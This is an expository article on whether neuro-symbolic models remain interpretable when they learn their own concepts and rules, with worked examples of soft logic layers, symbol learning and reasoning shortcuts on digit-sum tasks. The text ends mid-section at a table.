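# Do neuro-symbolic models stay transparent when they learn their own symbols, and how to test it

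## What neuro-symbolic models are and what it means for them to be transparent

A neuro-symbolic model is a machine-learning system that combines a neural network with explicit rules. The network turns raw input, such as the pixels of an image, into symbols, and the rules turn the symbols into an answer. An ordinary neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights, and people cannot read the reasons for its answers directly from those weights. Rules over symbols look easier for a person to check line by line, so people often call neuro-symbolic models transparent, or interpretable by design. This description is easiest to defend when people have written the rules and fixed what the symbols mean. In a growing number of systems, training supplies the rules, the meanings or both, which makes it much less clear what someone learns about the model by reading its rules.

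### The two-part design

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) describes the architecture shared by the models it reviews. A *concept extractor*, usually a neural network, maps an input x to probabilities p(C | x) for a set of concepts C, which are properties of the input such as "red light" or "the digit is 4". An *inference layer* then derives the label y from the concepts, using a logical formula K that relates the two.

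The MNIST-SumParity task shows both parts on a small scale. The input is two images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the model has to answer whether the sum of the two digits is odd. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) treats the values of the digits as concepts C₁ and C₂, each between 0 and 9, and writes the rule as y = 1 if and only if C₁ + C₂ is odd. The task is still used as a benchmark, for instance in *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026).

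Suppose the images show a 3 and a 4. The extractor gives the first image a probability of 0.9 of being a 3 and 0.1 of being an 8, and the second a probability of 0.8 of being a 4 and 0.2 of being a 9. One widely used family of models, whose best-known member is the logic-programming language DeepProbLog, computes the probability of a label by adding up the probabilities of all concept values that agree with it under the rule:

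p(y | x; K) = (1/Zₓ) Σ_c 1[(c, y) ⊨ K] · p(c | x)

The bracketed term equals 1 when the concept values c and the label y together satisfy K, and 0 otherwise; Zₓ scales the results so that they add up to 1. If the two images are independent, the pair (3, 4) has probability 0.72, (3, 9) has 0.18, (8, 4) has 0.08 and (8, 9) has 0.02. The sums 7 and 17 are odd, so "odd" has probability 0.74 and "even" has 0.26. Anyone who looks at the intermediate values can see that 0.72 of the 0.74 comes from the correct pair, (3, 4), and the other 0.02 from (8, 9), which leads to the right answer through two wrong digits.

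Training adjusts the extractor's weights to make the correct label more probable. It usually relies on labels alone, because annotating every concept by hand is expensive. In MNIST-SumParity, the training data are then pairs of images marked "odd" or "even", with no record of which digits they show.

### What people write and what training supplies

To say that a model learns its own symbolic components can refer to any of four arrangements, which differ in what people fix beforehand.

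| Arrangement | Stock of symbols | Which inputs fall under which symbol | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules given, concepts learned without labels | People | Training | People |
| Concepts given, rules learned | People | People | Training |
| Concepts and rules both learned | People fix the number of symbols and values | Training | Training |
| Vocabulary invented | Training | Training | Training |

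In MNIST-SumParity with a written parity rule, the model is given the rule and learns the concepts. People choose the names 0 to 9, and training determines which images each name applies to.

In other cases, the concepts are given, either by labels that name the digit in every image or by the named columns of a table, and the model must learn the rule that connects them to the answer. *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (2025) discusses networks of this kind, whose neurons compute AND and OR combinations instead of the usual weighted sums. These networks are meant to learn a logical mechanism, built from AND, OR and NOT, that relates inputs to outputs.

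When training has to find both the concepts and the rule, people provide little more than empty slots. Deep Symbolic Learning, for example, learns its concepts together with a truth table that maps them to answers. Bortolotti and colleagues point out that concepts learned this way are anonymous. Value number 6 has no name until somebody compares it with annotated images and works out which digit it tracks. The learned concepts and rule may also differ from the ones people had in mind. If no training pair has an even digit followed by an odd one, a model can represent each digit by its parity, subtract where it should add, and still label every training pair correctly.

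When a model learns its own symbols, even the number of symbols isn't fixed in advance. Training might produce ten values per image, or two, or a symbol for "contains a closed loop" that has no counterpart in arithmetic.

The phrase "learning its own symbolic components" covers all four rows of the table, though the row with given rules qualifies only in part, since people wrote both the names and the formula. It qualifies because a symbol consists of a name and the set of things the model applies that name to, and the model learns this set in training. The phrase excludes only models with written rules and fully annotated concepts, and those annotations are too expensive for most applications.

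### Three conditions that can fail separately

Calling such a model transparent makes several claims. One is *fidelity*, which means that the printed rule is the rule the model actually runs. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023), a literature review, defines fidelity as the accuracy of extracted rules against the network's own predictions, and distinguishes it from their accuracy against the true answers. In the running example, fidelity fails if the printed rule is "odd sum, answer odd" but the layer that computes the answer, working on graded scores, outputs "even" for some pairs of a 3 and a 4.

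Such a gap can hardly arise when a symbolic engine executes the exact formula that people wrote. It can arise when somebody extracts a formula from trained weights or, less obviously, when the written formula is used only during training. The Semantic Loss, for example, penalizes the network during training for outputs that break the formula. Marconato and colleagues explain that the trained network then produces its answers without using the formula. The penalty makes violations less likely but does not rule them out.

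*Grounding* is the condition that each concept means what people call it. It fails if the concept named "the digit is 1" is active for every odd digit and the concept named "the digit is 0" is active for every even digit. Bortolotti and colleagues use this case to show that accurate labels do not guarantee grounding. When the task is to predict whether a sum of digits is odd or even, replacing each digit by its remainder after division by 2 leaves the answer unchanged, so the model can answer perfectly while distinguishing only odd digits from even ones. Researchers call such a solution a reasoning shortcut.

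Concepts can be well grounded even if their labels are initially wrong. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) treats reordered or rescaled concepts as harmless because a person can still give each one the right human name, which the paper calls name transfer. If value 7 is active for exactly the images of a 3, a person can rename it "3" when printing the rule without losing anything. Renaming cannot fix the collapse into parity, because no single digit name fits a concept that covers five digits. Calling the concept "odd" would be accurate, but the model would still not recognise individual digits, and nobody could reuse its concepts to add them.

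The remaining condition is *readability*, which means that a person can read the rule and use it. Suppose the learned rule is a truth table with 100 rows, one for each pair of digits, and 50 of them are marked "odd". Even if the table matches the running model exactly and the digits are perfectly grounded, a reader would probably miss one wrong row. The rule-extraction review measures comprehensibility by size, meaning the number of rules and the number of conditions in each. Size is easy to count but is only a stand-in for comprehensibility, because a short rule over unfamiliar concepts can be harder to use than a long one over digits.

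The model that reduces digits to parity shows that the grounding can be wrong even when the other conditions are met. Its rule is a single line written by people, so it is very easy to read, and the inference layer executes exactly that rule.

Formal work on interpretability arrives at a similar division by another route. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, begin with a person's ability to predict the model. Let m be the model, h the person's own way of reasoning, and τ a translation of the model's variables into the person's terms. The model is interpretable to that person if

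τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x.

In words, a user who translates the model's answer gets the same result as if they had translated its input and reasoned from it unaided. By this definition, interpretability depends on the user, and it comes in degrees because the equality may hold for some inputs and fail for others. Checking it over raw pixels is infeasible, since even an image of ten by ten black-or-white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰. Checking it over concepts is feasible when there are few of them. Two digits, for example, have 100 combinations, which a person could go through in an afternoon.

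Yet the parity model passes a check confined to concepts. Given images of a 7 and a 4, its concept values are 1 and 0. A user translates these as "one" and "zero", adds them, and correctly expects "odd". The same method works for every other pair. Requiring the translation to be *sound* as well rules this case out. A translation is sound if each term applies to the same objects before and after translation. In an example from Barbiero and colleagues, "red" may become the Latin "rubrum" but not "unum" ("one"), because some red things are not ones. Similarly, the model's "1" applies to an image of a 7 but the user's "one" does not, so the translation is unsound.

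*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by much the same group, turns this into four testable conditions. The user can predict the model's outputs; the model's variables have the same meaning as the user's; the model has a form the user can reason about; and it retains only the information the task needs. Shared meaning is grounding, and a form the user can reason about is close to readability. Fidelity falls under prediction, because anyone who reasons from a printed rule that the model does not follow will eventually mispredict its outputs. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that predictability is necessary but not sufficient for interpretability.

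### The argument for transparency by design

People who consider neuro-symbolic models transparent by design argue that every answer passes through a small number of named intermediate values, so a person can trace a wrong answer back to the symbol that caused it and correct it there. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) gives an example from CLEVR, a collection of questions about rendered scenes of simple solids. A model wrongly answered "rubber", and inspecting the intermediate symbols traced the error to a single misclassification of a green cylinder as rubber, in an image where the material was hard to make out. A neural network that goes directly from image to answer has no such symbols to inspect.

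The example is persuasive, but it depends on where the symbols came from. In that system, a foundation model (a large network pretrained on broad data) extracted them, and the word "rubber" had an established use before the task began. A concept that gets its meaning only from one task's labels has no such prior use.

Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) argue in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that neuro-symbolic models can typically count as interpretable by design when the complexity of the symbolic reasoning is bounded and the neural and symbolic parts attach the same meanings to the symbols. Users can then see which symbols led to a prediction and how, correct the mistaken ones, and perhaps fine-tune the model so that it does not repeat the error. They also recommend keeping the symbolic part explicit when the model is in use, so that users can inspect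 it, rather than turning it into a training penalty. Their conditions correspond closely to readability, grounding and fidelity.

They add that even when the provisos are met and an explanation of this kind is faithful to the symbolic computation, it does not by itself explain how the network produced its symbols. For example, "odd, because 3 + 4 = 7" does not explain why the network classified the first image as a 3. Studying that takes other methods, such as tracing the network's internal circuits.

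Another of their examples shows that a correct trace can be worth very little. A model classifies three images of digits, and its only training signal is that the first two predicted digits must add up to the third. Assigning 0 to every image satisfies this constraint. The resulting explanation, 0 + 0 = 0, is short and matches the computation, but it has nothing to do with the images.

Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, makes a stronger claim about systems that act, such as one that pays refunds to customers. Yang argues that an explanation after the fact comes too late for these systems, and calls for an architecture whose computation passes through intermediate checkpoints that are natively meaningful to people and that people can alter, with the effects carrying through to the output. Staff could then inspect a refund amount and change it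 before any money moves. Yang proposes building this architecture with neuro-symbolic models, arguing that symbolic representations are "human-understandable by construction".

Yang grants that people usually define the set of possible concepts in advance, while an opaque computation, such as a neural network, fills in the values. Only the form is therefore understandable by construction. For example, we know that a field called "first digit" holds a number from 0 to 9, but whether that number matches the digit in the image depends on training. Marconato and colleagues suggest that this difference is easy to overlook because people are used to ordinary logic programming, where a symbol's name matches its meaning because the programmer decides both. They carry that assumption over to models in which a network learns the meaning. In the researchers' view, interpretability depends on whether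 the concepts are properly grounded.

Yang's definition is hard to satisfy for models that learn concepts and rules together. It requires checkpoints to be "natively" meaningful, which Yang defines as having meaning without external recovery tools. Anonymous concepts get their names only when someone matches them against annotated data after training, and that matching is an external recovery tool. The argument from construction therefore fits best when people supply the vocabulary, and it gives no support when the model learns its own.

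Zhang and Sheng (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, classified 191 studies by explainability and found the results "less evident than imagined". They rated 74 studies low and 110 medium-low, together 96 per cent of the total. Of the rest, they rated 3 medium, 1 medium-high and 3 high. The grade depended on whether people can read the representation that connects the network to the logic and whether they can follow the decision process. One method with explicit rules over concepts such as digits still received the lowest grade, because network weights produce the concepts. Deep Symbolic Learning was rated medium-low.

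These grades are two reviewers' judgements of published designs. The reviewers did not test whether users understood any of the models, and a stricter or more lenient reading of "partially explicit", the label for the medium-low group, could move many studies to a different grade. The top grade is still informative, because all three studies in it build on logical neural networks, in which each neuron corresponds to an element of a logical formula. Two of the three learn rules from knowledge bases, where the facts are already symbolic, so they avoid the difficulty of learning symbols from images. Even a high grade does not show that a model's symbols are grounded, since the criteria cover whether people can read the representation but not whether its symbols are named correctly.

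## How a network learns its own rules, formulas and concepts

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a tiny change in each weight would change the error, then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces it. A rule cannot change by tiny amounts because it either includes a condition or leaves it out. Adding the condition "the first digit is odd" switches a rule's output from 1 to 0 on some inputs and does not change it on the rest, so the error has no slope for gradient descent to follow.

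Trying every rule is feasible only for small problems. In a rule that joins its conditions with AND, each concept can appear as is, negated or not at all, so 20 concepts allow 3²⁰ rules, about 3.5 billion, even before rules are combined. Older methods build a rule greedily, one condition at a time, or use a logical solver to search for it. Johnson, Kerce and Fekri (2025), in *GLIDR*, note that the solvers often struggle with many noisy background facts and connect poorly to continuous data. Most current designs therefore replace the yes-or-no choice about including each condition with a number between 0 and 1, train that number by gradient descent, and turn it back into a choice at some point.

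### Soft logic layers

The most direct version gives each concept cᵢ a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, which expresses how firmly the rule includes that concept. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Transparent Classification with Multilayer Logical Perceptrons and Random Binarization*, build whole networks from two formulas of this kind:

AND(c) = ∏ᵢ (1 − wᵢ(1 − cᵢ))

OR(c) = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − wᵢcᵢ)

A concept with weight 0 contributes a factor of 1 to either product, so it has no effect. When all weights and concepts are exactly 0 or 1, the formulas give ordinary AND and OR over the concepts with weight 1.

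Suppose an AND has weights 0.9 and 0.6, and the first concept is true (1) while the second is false (0). The factors are 1 − 0.9 × 0 = 1 and 1 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.4, so the soft AND is 0.4. Rounding both weights to 1 gives the rule "c₁ AND c₂", which outputs 0 on this input. No Boolean rule outputs 0.4, but the intermediate value makes training possible. If the correct answer is 0, the squared error is 0.16 and its slope with respect to the second weight is −0.8. A gradient descent step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises that weight to 0.68 and lowers the output to 0.32. If the correct answer were 1, the same calculation would lower the weight, moving the AND towards a rule that ignores the second concept.

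These networks usually handle negation by listing every concept twice, once as it is and once negated. A layer of ANDs followed by a layer of ORs can then express any set of if-then rules. If a means "the first digit is odd" and b means "the second digit is odd", the parity rule from MNIST-SumParity is (a AND NOT b) OR (NOT a AND b), which needs two AND units and one OR unit. To read the trained network, a person rounds each weight, usually at 0.5, and writes down the conditions that are left. The rule part is then fully symbolic, and only the concept extractor, if there is one, remains neural.

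Long products cause trouble during training, because the slope for one weight is the product of all the other factors. For an AND over 100 false concepts with weights of 0.5, that product is about 10⁻³⁰, and the weight hardly moves. Wang and colleagues start all weights between 0 and 0.1, where the factors stay close to 1. Baugh, Cingillioglu and Russo (2023), in *Neuro-symbolic Rule Learning in Real-world Classification Tasks*, use a unit that needs no product. It codes true as 1 and false as −1 and computes

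y = tanh(Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + β), with β = δ(maxᵢ|wᵢ| − Σᵢ|wᵢ|)

where tanh squeezes the sum into the range from −1 to 1 without changing its sign. Setting δ to 1 makes the unit an approximate AND, and setting it to −1 makes it an approximate OR. With two weights of 1 and δ = 1, for instance, β is −1 and the sum is positive only if both inputs are true. Training increases the size of δ gradually from 0.1 to 1, so the units start out close to ordinary neurons and become logical later.

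Rounding the weights after training changes the calculation, and the resulting rule can perform far worse than the network it came from. Wang and colleagues prepare the network for this with *random binarization*. At intervals during training, the procedure picks a random subset of the weights, rounds them to 0 or 1, and holds them fixed while the others adapt. It then restores the original values and picks a new subset, so each weight repeatedly adjusts to other weights that are already rounded.

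Another remedy is to change the arithmetic. *Logic of Hypotheses* (Bizzaro and Daniele, 2025) computes AND as a minimum and OR as a maximum, a system known as Gödel logic. Rounding the inputs and weights first then gives the same answer as rounding the output afterward, provided no value is exactly 0.5. The product formulas lack this property. With two weights of 0.4 on two false concepts, the soft AND is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which rounds to false. Rounding the weights first deletes both conditions and leaves an empty rule, which is always true. The Gödel version gives min(0.6, 0.6) = 0.6, which also rounds to true. However, training with Gödel logic can stall at a poor solution that no small change improves. Bizzaro and Daniele add random noise to the parameters at every training step to help it escape.

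Other methods compute answers with the discrete rule throughout training and approximate only the gradient. The *straight-through estimator* computes the answer with rounded weights but updates the unrounded weights as if they had not been rounded. *Gradient grafting* runs a discrete and a continuous model side by side and passes the error at the discrete output back through the continuous model. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) uses grafting to train FLARE, in which each rule raises or lowers a class's score in proportion to how true the rule is. FLARE predicts the class with the highest score.

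They also examined which parts of such a learner matter and found that most of the performance came from the points. Random rules with learned points were more accurate than every published gradient-trained rule learner they tested. Someone who reads only the conditions of such a model could therefore miss most of what makes it accurate, because a sensible-looking rule may carry far fewer points than an arbitrary one.

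### Networks that become formulas

In Łukasiewicz logic, which also has truth values between 0 and 1, a neuron can compute a logical connective exactly. The neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a bias b, then cuts the result off at 0 and 1. The connectives are max(0, x + y − 1) for x AND y, min(1, x + y) for x OR y, and 1 − x for NOT x. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (Leandro, 2026) starts from an older result about neurons whose weights are all 1, −1 or 0, where inputs with weight 0 have no effect. If p inputs have weight 1 and n have weight −1, a bias of 1 − p makes the neuron an AND and a bias of n makes it an OR. In both cases, the inputs with weight −1 are negated.

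For example, weights of 1 and −1 with a bias of 0 give "x AND NOT y". If x is 0.7 and y is 0.2, the neuron outputs 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, and the formula gives 0.7 + 0.8 − 1, which is also 0.5. The two agree on values between 0 and 1 as well as on 0 and 1 themselves. However, the reader has to accept an unfamiliar AND, in which two conditions that are each half true combine to give 0.

Training has to drive the weights to these integer values, which Leandro calls crystallization. He compares three ways of doing it:

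- The Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm, a fast method that uses curvature information, took an average of 6.2 iterations on MONK-3, a small artificial benchmark. It may still settle at weights that are not near integers.
- Straight-through estimation produced integer weights in every trial on all six datasets.
- Proximal regularization, which draws the weights towards integers during training, also crystallized consistently, but the resulting networks failed on datasets with dense features.

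On MONK-3 the method recovered the formula NOT (body shape OR jacket colour), where the two names stand for truth-valued inputs. The formula describes the network exactly and classified 97.2 per cent of the cases correctly.

A neuron with integer weights can still be unreadable, because its bias may match neither AND nor OR. The extraction procedure then splits the neuron into smaller ones and, if no split reproduces it exactly, keeps the closest formula. Leandro makes deeper networks easier to read by adding connections that carry a layer's input past the layer and merge it with the layer's output. A merging neuron has two inputs with weight 1, so a bias of −1 makes it an AND and a bias of 0 makes it an OR. If the bypassed layer has not crystallized, a person can still read the formula's overall structure, but not all of its parts.

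### Rules about relations

Rules can also describe relations between things. The rule grandparent(X, Y) ← parent(X, Z) AND parent(Z, Y) makes X a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of some Z who is a parent of Y. The learner usually starts from a knowledge graph, a collection of facts like "Ann is a parent of Bob", and has to find which relation belongs in each slot of the rule.

Neural-LP, DRUM and GLIDR replace this choice with a weighted mixture. Suppose the weights in both slots are 0.8 for "parent" and 0.2 for "brother". The graph records that Ann is a parent of Bob, Bob is a parent of Cleo, and Bob is a brother of Dan. The first slot leads from Ann to Bob with strength 0.8. The second leads from Bob to Cleo with strength 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and to Dan with strength 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If the training data list Ann as a grandparent of Cleo but not of Dan, gradient descent shifts weight from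 "brother" to "parent" in the second slot.

Neural-LP and DRUM learn only chain-shaped rules, in which each variable connects to the next. GLIDR has a slot for a relation between every pair of variables (six slots for four variables), so its rules can branch and form loops. An always-true relation fills the slots a rule does not need, and an inverse of each relation lets GLIDR use it in either direction. To score a query, GLIDR keeps a list of scored candidate entities for each variable. It passes these lists along the slots and lowers an entity's score whenever a relation rules it out. If a variable has no candidates left, the rule fails.

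The vocabulary in these systems comes from the graph, so people can read the relation names directly. During training, though, the mixture blends several rules and need not behave like any one of them. Extraction either keeps the strongest relation in each slot or, where the weight is split, joins the strong candidates with OR. Johnson and colleagues give an example learned from data about families:

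niece(X, Y) ← niece(X, Z) AND (aunt(Y, X) OR uncle(Y, X)) AND brother(Y, Z)

The last condition requires Y to be somebody's brother, so the "aunt" alternative can never apply. Reading the rule reveals this error, which an accuracy score would not have located. GLIDR trains the slot weights directly, whereas Neural-LP and DRUM use another neural network to produce them, so part of the explanation for their rules lies in that network.

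### A new rule for each input

A fixed rule set can be too rigid for complicated data. *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) proposes the Deep Concept Reasoner, in which neural networks write a rule for each input. Every concept has a truth value and an *embedding*, a list of numbers with no individual meaning. For each class, one network uses the embeddings to determine whether a concept should appear plain or negated, and another determines whether it is relevant. A logical calculation then applies the rule to the truth values alone.

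In one example, a fruit is soft (1), not round (0) and yellow (1). The networks mark "soft" as irrelevant, "round" as negated and "yellow" as plain, which gives the rule "banana if NOT round AND yellow". Both conditions hold, so the output is 1. A person can read this rule and check it against the truth values, but cannot see why the networks produced it.

That gap matters because the networks could in principle produce either output, whatever the concepts are. If they mark each concept to match its current truth value, every condition holds and the output is 1. If they mark a relevant concept the opposite way, the output is 0. As Barbiero and colleagues point out, the embeddings may hold more information than the truth values. The choice of rule can therefore depend on information the rule does not mention. They summarize a class by joining all the rules generated on the training data with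 OR, but a new input may still receive a rule that is not on the list.

*CLMN* (2025) applies the same pair of networks to language models. According to the paper, a classifier that uses only the learned concept rules, without the full feature vectors, will perform badly. This suggests that much of the useful information in this setting lies outside the concepts.

*Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) presents the Concept-based Memory Reasoner, which limits the network to a fixed set of learned rules. Each rule marks every concept as positive, negative or irrelevant, and a neural selector picks one rule for each input. People can read the whole set before using the model, edit the learned rules and add new ones.

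They can also prove properties that hold whichever rule the selector picks. If the rulebook for "apple" contains only "red AND round" and "green AND round", the model can never predict "apple" when the concept "round" is false. Formal verification software can check such properties automatically by treating the selector's choice as unknown.

The selector is still neural, and with a poor set of rules it can determine the answer alone. Debot and colleagues prove that three rules are enough for the model to match any neural classifier: one that is always true, one that requires every concept and one that requires the absence of every concept. The selector picks the always-true rule to answer yes. To answer no, it picks one of the other two that the current concepts don't satisfy. All three rules are easy to read, but they don't explain why the selector chose yes or no. To discourage this, Debot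 and colleagues train the rules to resemble typical combinations of concepts in the positive examples.

### Formulas for quantities

When the inputs are quantities such as mass and distance, an equation is often a more natural result than a rule. *Equation-learning networks* contain units that compute operations such as products, squares and sines in place of the standard activation function. During training, a penalty pushes most of the weights to zero, and a person can read the equation from the connections that remain. If the only remaining unit multiplies mass m by height h and its output weight is 9.8, the network computes y = 9.8mh. The result depends on which operations the builder supplied. A network without division can only approximate an inverse-square law, probably with a long expression that makes the law hard to recognize.

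*Symbolic regression* searches directly for a formula, usually by altering and recombining candidates and keeping those that are accurate and short. The search becomes unmanageable with many inputs, so researchers apply it to small parts of a trained network. For example, a network that predicts the motion of planets might use one component to calculate the influence of each body on another, then add up the results. The component's recorded inputs and outputs involve only a few variables, so the search may recover a short force law from them. The formula summarizes the component, but the network keeps using the neural version unless the builder replaces it with the formula.

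A *Kolmogorov–Arnold network* puts a trainable function of one variable on every connection, and each node adds its inputs. Each function is a curve made of polynomial pieces, which a person can plot. Where a curve looks like a logarithm or a square, the builder can substitute the known function and continue training. Because the nodes only add, even familiar operations may take an indirect form, such as exp(log x + log y) for the product of two positive numbers. Curves that match no known function stay as plots, which people can inspect but not easily write as an equation.

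### Learning the symbols as well

The designs described so far mostly combine concepts that already have names. Deep Symbolic Learning (Daniele, Campari and colleagues, 2022) learns its concepts as well as its truth table. On the MNIST sum task, it trains on pairs of digit images labelled only with their sum, without being given the individual digits or the rules of addition.

For each image, a neural network assigns a confidence to each of ten internal symbols, and the model picks one. During training it usually picks the symbol with the highest confidence, and occasionally a random one to help it explore. The symbols chosen for the two images select a cell in a ten-by-ten table, which contains the answer. The model learns the table in the same way, by keeping a weight for each of the 19 possible sums in each cell and picking one.

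Picking a symbol has no gradient, but the model's confidence in that choice does. The model uses the lowest confidence among its choices as its confidence in the whole answer. Suppose it picks symbol 7 for an image of a 3 with confidence 0.9 and symbol 2 for an image of a 5 with confidence 0.6, and the table cell for (7, 2) contains 8 with confidence 0.7. The answer is correct, so training raises the lowest confidence, 0.6. If the cell had contained 11, the answer would have been wrong, and training would have lowered the 0.6. Each example therefore adjusts the confidence of only one choice, either in reading an image or in the table.

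The model reached 98.8 per cent accuracy on the sum task, compared with 97.2 per cent for DeepProbLog, which was given the addition rule. Daniele and colleagues also tested a version with 20 available symbols and a separate network for each image, which reached 97.9 per cent and learned to leave the surplus symbols unused. After training, people can inspect the complete table, but a neural network still maps pixels to symbols.

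Researchers in inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from examples, use the term *predicate invention* for creating a symbol that nobody supplied. A hidden unit in a soft logic layer is a mild case. For example, a unit that computes "a AND NOT b" is a new predicate, but it is defined in terms of known ones, so a person can work out a name for it. The anonymous symbols in Deep Symbolic Learning have no such definition.

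A bottleneck allows a network to invent its own symbols. Information has to pass through a few discrete values to reach the answer, so training favours the distinctions that help predict it. Daniele and colleagues trained a system to add multi-digit numbers and gave it an internal state with two values, s₀ and s₁, without specifying what either meant. The system learned one addition table for each value. People would call the state a carry, although either value could stand for "carry the one".

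*DeepSym* (2020) learns symbols for a robot's surroundings. A network takes an image of an object from above and compresses it into a code, using a layer whose units output only 0 or 1. It then has to predict the effect of the robot's action from the code and the action. Each code represents a category, so two units allow at most four categories. Objects tend to share a category when telling them apart does not improve the predictions. For example, a ball and a cylinder on its side might share one because both roll when pushed. *DeepSym* searches for the smallest number of units that still gives competitive predictions. The network can then use these codes as inputs when it learns about pairs of objects, so later symbols build on earlier ones.

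Researchers can also create symbols after training a network. For a dataset of molecules without concept labels, Barbiero and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network, then grouped its internal representations into clusters and used each cluster as a concept. These symbols depend on the network's representations and on the clustering method, including how many clusters it produces.

Daniele and colleagues named their model's symbols by finding the one-to-one matching between symbols and true digits that agreed best, and they reordered the table accordingly. This assumes that each symbol corresponds to one digit, which a separate test has to establish.

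### Ease of training and ease of reading

Graf and Emami (2024), in *Three Pathways to Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Interpretable Model and Policy Networks*, describe the resulting trade-off as "the more learnable, the less interpretable". They studied controllers for heating and cooling buildings, including a softened decision tree. Each node in an ordinary tree tests one condition, such as whether the current price of power exceeds a threshold. A node in the softened tree compares a weighted sum of all the measurements with a threshold and sends the input down both branches with different probabilities. Gradient descent can adjust every part of this tree, but a person can no longer follow a single path through it to an action.

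Builders can choose which difficulty to accept. Models that make discrete choices during training are easier to read at the end, but they often need help to train. The Gödel networks need noise, and Deep Symbolic Learning mastered long additions only after starting with single digits. Models that stay soft until the end train more smoothly, but the rounding step can then go wrong. Permanently keeping a neural selector or rule writer makes high accuracy easier to reach, but nobody can read how that component makes its decision. This tradeoff is reasonable if the important guarantees can be proved from the rulebook alone, as in the "apple" example, but hard to justify if people need to know why a particular case fell under a particular rule.

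Existing knowledge can make the choice less severe. Graf and Emami set the initial weights of their tree to reproduce a working rule-based controller, so training started from rules people already understood. Bizzaro and Daniele go further by letting the builder write the known parts of a formula and list alternatives only for the unknown parts. For example, [a, b] AND [c, d] AND NOT e allows four possible rules, because training picks one symbol from each pair of brackets. Training has far less to search, and people know the form of the rule in advance.

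## Before training: counting the unintended solutions a task allows

A model that learns from answers alone can learn only the distinctions that affect the answers. The MNIST sum task is unusual because every difference between digits affects the sums. Two images of a 3 add up to 6 and two images of a 5 add up to 10, so if the network gave both digits the same symbol, one cell of its addition table would have to contain both 6 and 10. Each digit therefore needs its own symbol, and the sums then determine every cell. Deep Symbolic Learning is free to choose only which symbol stands for which digit.

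MNIST-SumParity constrains the model much less, since a network can reduce every digit to its parity and still get every label right. More training pairs would not help, because parity alone gives the right label for those too. Marconato and colleagues state the general result for extractors that can learn any function. If the true rule gives the same answer for different concept values, even unlimited labeled data does not single out the correct extractor.

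Because the problem comes from the task, people can check for it before training by working out which solutions would fit the training data.

### Describing a solution without pixels

Let g stand for the true concept values of an input, such as (3, 4) for images of a 3 and a 4, and let c stand for the values the model assigns. Bortolotti and colleagues describe any concept-based model by two maps. The map α leads from true concepts to learned ones:

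α(g) = the average of f(x) over all inputs x whose true concepts are g

Here f(x) is the extractor's output, a probability for each possible c. If the network reads every 3 as symbol 7, α sends 3 to 7. If it reads a tenth of them as symbol 2, α sends 3 to a mixture of the two. The map β leads from concepts to answers, and β(c) is the answer the inference layer gives when it is certain of c. The true rule is β*. A model fits the training data perfectly if

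β(α(g)) = β*(g) for every g in supp(G)

where supp(G), the support, is the set of concept combinations that occur in the training data.

If people wrote the rule, β equals β* and only α is undetermined. A *reasoning shortcut* is then any α that satisfies this equation, that the extractor can learn, and that differs from the identity, which maps every g to itself. One example is replacing each digit with its parity. The definition also covers an extractor that correctly identifies every combination in the training data but misidentifies one absent from it.

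The identity is too strict a standard when the model learns the rule as well, because its symbols have no names yet. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore say that a model has the *intended semantics* if

α(g) = ψ(P(g)) and β(c) = β*(P⁻¹(ψ⁻¹(c)))

P reorders the concepts, and ψ renames the values of each concept one-to-one. The learned rule has to undo both changes and then apply the true rule. A *joint reasoning shortcut* is a pair (α, β) that fits the training data perfectly but lacks the intended semantics. The error may be in the concepts, the rule or both.

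The two standards treat renaming differently. Suppose a network swaps the symbols for 3 and 5. If a person wrote the parity rule, the swap counts as a shortcut, because that person had already decided what "3" means. If the model learned the rule too, the swap is harmless, because a person can switch the names back in both the concepts and the rule.

### Two bits, worked through

A task small enough to solve by hand illustrates the definitions. The input is two images, each showing a 0 or a 1, and the answer is their XOR, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. The same extractor reads each image separately. It can read them correctly, swap 0 and 1, call everything 0 or call everything 1. The rule is a truth table with four cells, each holding 0 or 1, so there are 16 possible tables. Combined with the four ways of reading the images, that gives 4 × 16 = 64 candidate solutions.

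Suppose the training data contain all four pairs of bits. An extractor that maps every bit to 0, or every bit to 1, fails because it sends all four pairs to the same cell, which would need to hold both answers. The correct reading and the swapped reading each use all four cells, and the labels fill them in as XOR in both cases, because flipping both bits does not change whether they differ. So two solutions fit, and both have the intended semantics. If people had written the XOR rule, the swapped reading would count as a reasoning shortcut, and Marconato and colleagues find that it is the only one.

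If we remove the pair (0, 1) from the training data, each reading leaves one cell of the table unused, so training can put either value there.

| Reading of the images | Learned rule | Answer for the missing pair (0, 1) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | c₁ XOR c₂ | 1 | Intended |
| Correct | c₁ AND NOT c₂ | 0 | Joint shortcut |
| Swapped | c₁ XOR c₂ | 1 | Intended |
| Swapped | NOT c₁ AND c₂ | 0 | Joint shortcut |

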